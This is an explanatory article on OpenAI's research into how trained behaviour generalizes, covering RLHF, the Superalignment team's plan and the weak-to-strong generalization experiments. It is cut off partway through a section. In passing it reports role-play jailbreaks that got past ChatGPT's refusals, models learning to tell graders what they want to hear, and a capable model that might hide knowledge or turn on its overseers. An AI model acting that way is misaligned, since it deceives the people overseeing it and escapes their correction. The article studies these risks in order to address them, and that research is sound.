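# OpenAI's Research on How Trained Behaviour Generalizes, from the Superalignment Team to Its Successors

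## Why did OpenAI treat generalization as an alignment problem?

Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Every machine-learning system depends on it, because no dataset covers every case the system will meet. Engineers usually treat it as a question of how capable a system is. OpenAI also came to treat it as part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A model that has learned to be honest and careful on some requests will receive many others, and its safety depends on how much of that honesty and care carries over. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls generalization the "fundamental challenge of AI alignment". He adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of it and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

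In 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, which included researchers dedicated to studying generalization. OpenAI wanted this work done because of a weakness in how companies train language models.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. If given the line "Write a story about a wise frog", it may well add a second writing exercise, because such lines often appear in lists on web pages.

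Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the replies they thought a good assistant would give. A good reply to the frog request, for example, would be an actual story. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, using about 13,000 prompts.

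Next the contractors compared answers. They saw between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt and ranked them. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number as a score. For every pair of replies, training pushes the following quantity down:

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the reply the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other reply, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If one frog story scores 2 and another scores 1, the reward model in effect predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability σ(2 − 1), or about 73%.

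The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a training algorithm scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. InstructGPT wrote replies to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm adjusted InstructGPT accordingly. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model limited how much the model could exploit quirks in the scoring. The sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside a newer kind of RL that rewards a model for answers a computer can verify, as in much of mathematics.

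People provided the demonstrations and rankings, but they didn't grade the replies in that last stage. Their judgement had to generalize twice, first from the ranked replies to the new replies the reward model scored, and then from the training prompts to the prompts users would write.

### Inside and outside the training data

If a user asks InstructGPT, in English, for a story about a clever crow, the request is new but closely resembles the training prompts. Researchers call such an input in-distribution, or IID ("independent and identically distributed"). An out-of-distribution input differs markedly from the training data in domain, task, format or pressure. The difference is always a matter of degree, and a model can handle one kind of difference but fail on another.

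More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, but when Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote the story in French. GPT-3, given the same prompt, produced three more writing exercises. The evidence is thin, since the researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the point and did not count successes, and InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. Still, its ability to follow instructions had generalized well beyond English.

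Other trained behaviours generalized less well. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that it accepted the false premise because too few of its training prompts contained one. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT and became OpenAI's head of alignment, described a more worrying failure in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse help with crimes, yet users could get that help by asking the model to play a role. The refusals had not carried over to role play, even though instruction-following had carried over to German. Leike said he didn't know why, and he didn't think anyone did.

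### The supervision problem

A person could spot each of these failures. Anyone who reads French can see whether the frog reaches Greece, and if it doesn't, a developer can collect more French examples and train again. RLHF depends on people's ability to spot failures because it reinforces what they rate highly, and its results can only be as good as those ratings.

Collin Burns, an OpenAI researcher, described where this fails in the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). If a model writes a few lines of code that multiply two by two, a person can read them and see that the output will be four. A much more capable model might write code that no person understands. The paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which followed within days, gives the example of a million lines of such code. People could not tell whether the program does what the user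 wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model is answering questions about it honestly. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls people in this position "weak supervisors".

Human grading has two related problems. On the hardest cases, people will have no useful grade to give, so a model's behaviour there will depend on what it learned elsewhere. People will also give some grades that are wrong. Leike pointed out to Filan that RLHF rewards what the grader believes to be true, and a model trained this way may learn to say what people want to hear. A grader can prefer a familiar mistake to a correct answer that surprises them. Grades are noisy even on ordinary requests, as the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, though some of their disagreement, on stories about frogs for example, surely reflects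 taste.

Better models have since made the problem more pressing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes oversight as still dependent on human judgement, and the human overseer as "fast becoming the weak link". Outputs have grown longer and more complex, and graders who are short of time reward work that looks good but isn't.

One broad response is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people grade better, for instance by having a second model point out bugs that a person can then confirm. The other leaves people's grading ability as it is and tries to make good behaviour generalize from the cases they can grade to the ones they can't. Either could be enough on its own if it worked perfectly.

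Pretraining makes the second response more plausible than it sounds. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Human feedback would then only have to draw out that knowledge, which is easier than teaching it. Leike made a similar argument about morality. GPT-4 could already lay out a moral case from several philosophical positions, so the hard part would be getting a model to act on what it knew. He compared a model that failed to do so to a competent sociopath, who understands exactly what people want and decides against it.

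### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on the most extreme case of this problem, AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and then its chief scientist, would lead it with Leike. They aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over those four years. Leike told Filan that this meant 20% of everything the company had access to or had on order, and that the pledge might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. Sources familiar with the team later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to that share.

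The Superalignment team started with about 20 people and was expected to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year. OpenAI's previous alignment team had one group working on the company's current models and another on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT's success, the work on current models moved to product and other teams, where Leike guessed that more than a hundred people were doing it. The Superalignment team took over the work on future problems.

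Its leaders planned to align superintelligence by first building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly human ability that could take over most alignment research. People would align that first system with the best methods available, then run it on a very large scale and have it work out how to align its successors. Leike called the plan "somewhat crazy" because it uses AI to solve a problem that building AI creates, but he estimated an 85% chance that some version of it would eventually succeed.

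Filan pointed out that an automated alignment researcher must be inventive, able to plan, and expert in the ways AI systems go wrong, and asked Leike what would be left for it to solve if people could already make such a system trustworthy. Leike replied that the first system would need to be trustworthy only on research tasks, a much narrower range than everything a superintelligence might do. He also relied on the principle that checking research is easier than producing it. The plan depends heavily on this principle, which is open to doubt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI agents with no intention of sabotage would be likely to produce research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors nobody has noticed.

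The plan therefore has the same supervision problem it was meant to solve. Leike himself said that people could never review all the work of what might amount to millions of virtual researchers. They would check part of it and have to trust the rest.

### Where generalization stood in the plan

OpenAI divided the work into three stages. The first was training, for which the announcement paired scalable oversight with generalization. The second was validation, which included interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and automated searches for bad behaviour. In the third, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether their methods detected them. In a footnote, the founders also listed "favorable generalization properties during deployment" among the assumptions that might break down in future.

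Leike told Filan that he had at first wanted to keep generalization mostly in-distribution rather than depend on it for new kinds of tasks. If people review a random sample of everything a system does, the tasks they skip are of the same kind as the tasks they check. He distrusted out-of-distribution generalization because neural networks often do it badly and researchers understand it poorly. Sutskever kept asking what would follow if they did understand it, and Burns began to lead a small effort to find out.

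In the first experiments, the team split existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model got right, and hard ones, and looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. By December this work had produced the team's first paper, in which small models supervised large ones. Leike saw two uses for a successful method. Researchers could train a reward model on tasks they could judge and let it score the harder ones. Or they could reserve the method for an independent check, by training the automated researcher through scalable oversight and then asking a model trained by the generalization method whether the researcher's code hides a flaw.

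Interpretability research also addressed the question of what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, but did so by looking inside the model. Leike thought it was the more natural tool for finding deception. He was less sure that it could recover a model's own best beliefs, because a belief found inside the model might belong to a persona it was imitating.

Leike had reservations about generalization too. In his essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, written after the December paper, he conceded that using the method where nobody can check the answers means taking a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably know when people were doing this, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He preferred to combine generalization with methods that keep people examining what the model does.

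OpenAI has since studied two questions about generalization. The Superalignment team began by asking whether good behaviour carries over when the supervision is poor. The second question is whether bad behaviour carries over when a little of the training data is bad. Whatever allowed InstructGPT to go from English instructions to a story in French about a frog might also lead a model from a few bad examples to bad behaviour in general. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines one form of this worry, that models might learn from stories about malicious AI in their training text to behave like the AI in those stories.

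## Can a weak model train a stronger one to do better than itself?

In 2023 nobody could test whether people can supervise a superhuman model, because no such model existed. The Superalignment team instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. They trained the large model on a task using only the small model's imperfect answers, then measured how well it did the task.

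Burns and colleagues published the results in December 2023 and presented them the following July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In almost every pairing they tried, the large model outperformed the small model that had supervised it, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task and was smallest on the one closest to how OpenAI aligns its own models.

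### The experiment

One of the datasets, SciQ, consists of simple science questions. The researchers paired each question with a proposed answer, which the model had to classify as correct or incorrect. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that guessed would score 50%. Then they split the data in half.

They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half, using the correct labels. It has learned what the task is, but it is too small to do it well.

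The weak supervisor then labelled the second half of the data, which it had not seen. Each label was a probability, so a label of 0.7 meant that the supervisor gave a 70% chance that the proposed answer was correct. The researchers fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on these weak labels alone.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which they treat as the best the large model can do on the task. They tested the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on new questions and scored their responses against the correct answers.

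With a real superhuman model, nobody would have those correct answers. Burns and colleagues used them to measure results, but also consulted them many times while developing their methods, which risks fitting the methods to the test data. To limit this risk, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

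In a talk posted in February 2024, an audience member asked Burns and colleagues whether the plan was to align a weak model and have it pass its alignment on to a stronger one. Burns answered that he thought of people as the supervisors and expected them to do the job better than a small model would. The experiment uses a small model because its mistakes are easy to measure.

### Performance gap recovered

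The researchers summarize each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 50%. These numbers are realistic. On one language task, a GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62%, and GPT-4 trained on correct labels scored about 90%.

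A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse. A PGR of 100% means the student did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. Scores sometimes exceed 100%, but the researchers attribute this to random noise.

Because PGR is a share, it does not show how large the gap was. The table below compares two invented cases with two real ones from an experiment with images. The supervisor in that experiment was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were built on two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels.

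| Case | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Points gained | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, wide gap | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15 | 50% |
| Invented, narrow gap | 64% | 66% | 68% | 2 | 50% |
| AlexNet and the weaker DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 58% |
| AlexNet and the stronger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 42% |

The two invented students have the same PGR, although one gained 15 points and the other gained 2. In the image experiment, the student with the lower PGR is more accurate and gained almost twice as much as the other. Its PGR is lower only because its ceiling is much higher.

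A narrow gap also makes PGR unreliable. Overestimating a student's accuracy by one point raises its PGR by about 3 points when the gap is 30 points wide, and by 25 points when the gap is 4 points wide.

### How much the students recovered

Burns and colleagues first tried what they call naive fine-tuning, in which the student trains on the weak labels with nothing added to stop it from copying the mistakes in them.

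**Language tasks.** The researchers converted 22 datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets, into two-way classification tasks. The typical student recovered more than 20% of the gap even when its supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The second trend is encouraging because the gap between people and AI systems will presumably widen as the systems improve.

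The paper gives inconsistent figures for the widest gaps between supervisor and student. In the introduction, the researchers say that GPT-4 typically recovers "about half" of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it, but in the detailed results they report a median of about 25% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. In both passages, an improved training method raises the figure to nearly 80%, which suggests they describe the same pair of models. The lower figure has more support, since the researchers mention about 30% in the talk and about 20% in an appendix.

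EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, found the same basic effect consistently across 21 language datasets, so it does not depend on OpenAI's models.

In the chess puzzle task, the model read the moves of a game as text and had to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then labelled another 50,000 with its own preferred moves. The student trained on those labels. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

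For a given supervisor, larger chess students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the pattern in the language tasks. The ceiling kept rising with the size of the student, while the student's actual accuracy levelled off. If human supervision worked like this, it would draw out a shrinking share of what models could do as they improved. OpenAI's plan therefore depends on the size of the gap between human supervisors and the first models able to automate alignment research. The researchers assumed that these models would be only moderately superhuman, with a gap equivalent to perhaps a 10,000-fold difference in effective computing power at most.

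The chess results also show a weakness of PGR. It compares the student with its supervisor but does not account for what the student could do before fine-tuning. The base models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could already solve some of the puzzles. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same models without fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, even though the supervision made it worse.

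**Reward modelling.** The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. The researchers trained a small reward model on half of the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models, then used it to label the other half for training a larger model.

Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. All the accuracies on the researchers' graph lie between about 60% and 72%, so recovering 10% of the gap improves accuracy by about one percentage point at most. A single result that small could easily be noise, but the low scores recurred across many pairs of models.

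The ceiling was probably low because people often disagree about which reply is better, as InstructGPT's contractors did, and no model can reliably predict a preference that varies from person to person. This disagreement doesn't explain the low PGR, because PGR already compares the student with the same model trained on human labels.

In the talk, the researchers said they had some ideas about why reward modelling did worst but did not really understand it. In the conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that the comparison between two chatbot replies may not be "salient" to a base model, meaning nothing prominent in its internal activity corresponds to it. Tracking whether a reviewer liked a film helps a model predict the next word of the review, but tracking which of two replies a contractor would choose is much less useful for predicting text.

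To test this explanation, they gave the student extra training in predicting the text of ChatGPT conversations, without showing it any human ratings. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points. This supports the explanation, though people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have learned something about good answers from the text.

Burns and colleagues concluded from the three settings that strong models generalize beyond weak supervision, but that plain fine-tuning leaves much of their ability unused. In December 2023 they wrote that ordinary RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. By the time of the conference they had changed "will likely" to "may". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because they had tested only the reward-modelling step of RLHF and had used small models in place of people.

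### Why the student does not simply copy

It is odd that a student can beat its supervisor at all, because training pushes it to copy. On the language tasks, naive fine-tuning reduces this quantity for each example:

−[ w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s) ]

Here w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is correct, and s is the student's. The quantity is lowest when s equals w. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer a 70% chance of being right, the student does best in training by giving it 70% too. The student can therefore outperform its supervisor only if it doesn't fully minimize this quantity. With unlimited data and training, a large enough student would match its supervisor on every question, including the ones the supervisor gets wrong, and PGR would be zero.

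Burns and colleagues expected that the student might not copy all of its supervisor's mistakes, since the labels only have to draw out what the student learned in pretraining. The weak labels are right more often than wrong, so the rule "say whether the answer is true" fits most of them, and the student can adopt it with little change. To reproduce the mistakes, the student would have to learn something new and complicated from a limited number of examples, namely where a particular small model gets confused.

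An experiment on the student's internal activity supports this account. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model, on correct labels. Averaged over several language tasks, a probe on the original base model scored 72%, and a probe on the model after fine-tuning on weak labels scored 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal activity, even though many of those labels were wrong. The probe also scored noticeably higher than the student's own answers, so the student's internal activity contained information about the right answers that its outputs didn't reflect.

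The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student agrees with it only when it is right, the two will agree on 60% of the questions. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

The student models also copied their weak supervisors more as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. This isn't a usable method, because finding that moment requires the correct answers, but the result suggested to the team that discouraging imitation might help.

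Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model can in principle fit any pattern of labels more closely, and nothing in the training encouraged it to disagree with the supervisor. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when they have little training data.

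The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes therefore matters as well as the number. In a simplified version of the SciQ task, Burns and colleagues built a supervisor that used only some of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce its judgements exactly. The student improved very little on that supervisor. They then made labels with the same error rate by flipping correct answers at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so they cancel out with enough examples.

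In another test, the researchers put all the errors on the longest questions, and students learned those errors much faster than they learned the errors a small model naturally makes. Human errors are unlikely to be random, because people who grade AI outputs tend to be fooled by the same things, such as a confident tone or an answer that looks thorough, and a student could learn that pattern.

### Differences from human supervision

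Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make the results look better than they should.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the term "imitation saliency" for one difference between its experiments and the problem of supervising superhuman models. A superhuman model pretrained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what a human grader would say. The students in these experiments were not pretrained to predict a small language model's answers. A future model might therefore easily give the answer its grader would give, errors included, when people wanted its own best judgement.

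The researchers tested an extreme version of this by adding a line to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating that answer. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A real model would have to infer its grader's opinion, which is harder than reading it in the prompt. Still, the test shows that the student's improvement over its supervisor can vanish when imitation is easy enough, and the finding that larger students copy less is little reassurance about models trained on human text.

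The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining text came from people, who can already do most of the tasks in the experiment. Simple science questions like those in SciQ very likely appear in it, some with their answers. Given five worked examples in a prompt, the largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well as after fine-tuning on correct labels, so the knowledge was not hard to draw out. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might be about things no person has ever described, such as a new security flaw. It won't have learned to recognize the flaw by reading about it, and a few human labels may not be enough to draw that knowledge out.

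The image experiment addresses this problem because its DINO models were pretrained without labels. The students built on them still recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, so weak supervision can draw out knowledge that was not expressed in a model's pretraining data. That knowledge was fairly ordinary, however, since the task was to name the object in a photograph.

People might also label easy cases correctly but be unable to label hard ones, a kind of weak supervision that the main experiment does not cover. In a test described in an appendix, the researchers fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, and on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training data. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The chess result may not be typical, because in the language tasks, large models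 trained only on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

The tasks were simple compared with what AI systems now do. Most required a single classification, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Burns and colleagues also assumed that base models have no long-term goals of their own and so no motive to deceive their supervisors. A student that hid what it knew would pose a different problem from one that had learned the wrong thing from its labels.

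They also did not use the reward models to train a chatbot. Such training tends to find replies that score well for the wrong reasons, and a reward model that scores most ordinary replies correctly may still score these unusual ones wrongly. The researchers listed this as a question for future work.

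## How do the confidence loss and bootstrapping work?

In naive fine-tuning, nothing stops the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried three ways to improve on it. The auxiliary confidence loss gives some weight to the student's own answers during training. Bootstrapping uses a chain of increasingly large models, each supervising the next. Generative fine-tuning trains the student to predict text related to the task before it trains on any labels.

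Each method worked well in one setting, but none worked in every setting. The table gives the results as PGR. The percentages for language tasks are medians for the largest student with the smallest supervisor.

| Method | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | About 25% | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | About 10% |
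| Confidence loss | Nearly 80% | No result given | Did not work |
| Bootstrapping | Small gain | Clear gain, especially for larger students | No gain |
| Generative fine-tuning | No result given | No result given | 10 to 20 points higher |

### The confidence loss

On a two-way task, naive fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy between the supervisor's probability w and the student's probability s:

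CE(s, w) = −[ w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s) ]

The confidence loss adds a second cross-entropy, in which the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1, replaces the weak label:

L = (1 − a) · CE(s, w) + a · CE(s, h)

The rounded answer h is 1 if s is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The first term of the loss pulls the student towards the supervisor's probability, and the second pulls it towards certainty in its own answer. The weight a sets the balance between them. When a is 0, the method is naive fine-tuning.

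The label enters cross-entropy only as a multiplier, so the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(s, m), where m = (1 − a)w + a·h

The student in effect trains on a label m that blends the supervisor's answer with the student's own rounded answer, h. This label changes during training because h changes whenever the student's answer crosses the threshold.

Suppose a SciQ question is paired with a correct answer. The supervisor gives that answer a 30% chance of being correct, and the student gives it 90%. Then w is 0.3, s is 0.9 and, if the threshold is below 0.9, h is 1.

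| a | Blended label m | Loss | Pull on the student (m − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.64 | −0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 1.26 | −0.425 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.87 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.49 | −0.075 |

The pull is the negative of the loss's slope with respect to the raw score that the model converts into the probability s. A negative pull means that training lowers the student's confidence in the answer. When a is 0, training pushes the student towards 0.3, which would turn its right answer into a wrong one. When a is above about 0.29, the blended label is above 0.5, and a student that fitted it exactly would still answer correctly. When a is 0.75, the pull is an eighth as strong as when a is 0.

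Now suppose the proposed answer is wrong, so the supervisor's 0.3 is a good judgement and the student's 0.9 is a confident mistake. Every number in the table stays the same, because the formula doesn't depend on which of them is right. Naive fine-tuning would have corrected the student, but with a at 0.75, the confidence loss leaves the mistake almost unchanged.

Whether the method helps depends on which model is usually right when the two disagree. On a task with two possible answers, exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so the more accurate model is right more often. If a student is 20 points more accurate than its supervisor and they disagree on 30% of questions, the student is right in 25 of every 30 disagreements. If it is only one point more accurate and they disagree on 15%, it is right in 8 of every 15, and reinforcing its answers will do about as much harm as good.

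### The schedule and the threshold

Burns and colleagues raise the weight *a* steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. A gradual start makes sense because the student begins as a base model that has not yet learned what question it should answer. Its first confident answers may have little to do with whether a proposed answer is correct, so it first has to learn the task from the weak labels.

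The supervisor's direct influence fades quickly after that. When a is 0.5 and h is 1, the blended label is at least 0.5, however low the supervisor's probability. Once a reaches 0.5, the weak label for a question cannot outweigh the student's rounded answer to it, though labels on other questions can still change that answer. The largest students reach this point about 13% of the way through training. Because they train for two passes over the data, they have seen about a quarter of the examples by then.

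The researchers set the threshold t separately for each batch of 32 examples, so that exactly half of the student's predicted probabilities fall above it. They use half because the language datasets contain roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without some such constraint, the student could minimize the second term by giving every answer a 100% probability of being correct.

The constraint sometimes trains the student against its own predictions. If the student gives 20 answers in a batch a probability above 0.5, only the top 16 count as 1. The other four count as 0, so the second term pushes their probabilities down. Balancing the batches made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it helped significantly in a few cases.

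Balancing also makes the method practical only when a task has few possible answers and researchers can estimate how common each one is. A chatbot can reply to a request in countless ways, so there is no obvious equivalent of splitting the batch in half.

The team tried simpler ways to encourage confidence, such as rewarding any probability far from 0.5. These helped in early experiments that trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen model, but in full fine-tuning they generally did worse than the version with rounded answers. Another variant multiplied the two models' probabilities to make the target. It beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main method. Burns and colleagues thought this variant might be easier to adapt to tasks where a model writes its answer, because it does not depend on the rest of the batch.

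### Results on language tasks

The confidence loss is the improved training method that produced the PGR of nearly 80%. The largest student came close to the strong ceiling on many datasets, even with the smallest supervisor.

In the paper's abstract, Burns and colleagues describe this result as "close to GPT-3.5-level performance" from a GPT-2-level supervisor. They repeat the phrase in OpenAI's announcement, but also say there that the student typically performs "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". The second description is more modest and probably safer to rely on. Both refer to accuracy on language tasks with two possible answers, so neither means that a GPT-2-level model trained a chatbot as capable as GPT-3.5.

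For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. It also helped little, or did some harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, as one would expect, since a student only slightly stronger than its supervisor is less often right when they disagree. EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a benefit with an 8-billion-parameter student. The loss also did poorly on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels, since a student's confidence there is a poor guide to the right answer.

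The method also failed on ChatGPT preference data, the setting closest to RLHF. With naive fine-tuning, reward-model students were in most cases at most about one or two percentage points more accurate than their supervisors, so when the two disagreed, the students would have been right only slightly more than half the time. That may explain the failure, although the researchers give no reason.

### Whether the student copies less

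The confidence loss should work by reducing imitation, and Burns and colleagues checked this in two ways.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Under naive fine-tuning, the two often agreed on more questions than the supervisor had got right, so the student must have copied some of the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement significantly, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the method's most successful cases, the student was correct more often than it agreed with its supervisor. A student that scores 80% but matches its supervisor on only 75% of questions, for example, has learned the intended task better than it has learned to reproduce its training labels.

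The other check concerned overfitting, in which the student's accuracy rises and then falls during training. Developers commonly deal with this by early stopping, ending training when the model does best on examples held back from it. With only weak labels, they would have to stop when the student best matched the supervisor on those examples. Burns and colleagues compared this with stopping when the student's accuracy, measured against correct labels, was highest.

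On language tasks, using weak labels to decide when to stop training captured only about a third of the 15-point gain in PGR available from stopping at the true peak. This is not surprising, since a student that learns its supervisor's systematic errors will also match the supervisor better on new examples, which looks like progress when measured against weak labels.

When the gap between the models was wide, stopping training at the true peak beat stopping by weak labels by about 15 points with naive fine-tuning and about 5 with the confidence loss. The student still overfit with the confidence loss, but much less.

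But reducing imitation isn't enough by itself. When the team added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor's answers less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Standard ways of limiting how closely a model can fit its data, such as dropout and weight decay, brought no significant improvement either. These were preliminary tests without much tuning, so they do not rule the methods out. The team also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

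The confidence loss can help a student keep disagreeing with its supervisor only if the student disagrees in the first place. If the student's confident answer already copies the supervisor's, the second term just makes the student more certain of it. In the test that put the supervisor's answer into every question, average PGR with the confidence loss fell from about 80% to 4.6%, with an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. The confidence loss still did better than naive fine-tuning on several tasks.

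### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping keeps the same training objective but supervises the largest model through a chain of smaller ones. Only the first and smallest model trains on correct labels. It then labels data for a slightly larger model, which trains on those labels and labels fresh data for the next, and so on up to the largest model.

The idea of bootstrapping is older than the experiment, and OpenAI's plan to have an automated researcher align its successors relied on a version of it. In that plan, each system would do research and might invent better methods for the next step, whereas in the experiment each model only supplies labels.

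Chess was the natural place to test this, because naive fine-tuning worked fairly well there across narrow gaps and badly across wide ones. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three successively larger models could solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct solutions. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly and the PGR is 5%, the student reaches 23%. Now suppose instead that each model trains the next and every step has a PGR of 40%:

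- The first student reaches 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%.
- The second reaches 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%.
- The third reaches 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8) = about 56%.

These invented figures favour bootstrapping because they assume that every step recovers 40% of the gap. Each student falls short of its own ceiling before it becomes a supervisor, so the gap to the next model's ceiling grows from 20 points to 32 and then to 39. If wider gaps lower the PGR, the later steps will recover less than 40%. Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next, since there are no correct labels at the intermediate steps to remove them.

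Burns and colleagues used chains of this length, with two models between the first supervisor and the final student. Each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Under direct supervision, accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. In the conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues conjecture that this is because PGR in those settings did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened. If a long step works as well as a short one, there is little reason to break it up. On reward modelling, long and short steps both worked badly.

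This is awkward for the larger plan because bootstrapping helps when the main obstacle is the size of the gap, and on the task most like OpenAI's own alignment training, something else was wrong even when the gap was small. The researchers also left open whether repeated training on model-made labels would cause "model collapse", in which models deteriorate as they are trained on other models' outputs. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) later tested a chain through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini and found some protection against lost accuracy, but still "too much corruption of the strong model".

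### Making the task easier to find

The confidence loss and bootstrapping both assume that weak labels can draw out what the student model has already learned. This should work better when the task is more salient in the model's internal activity. Burns and colleagues looked for signs of salience in two ways.

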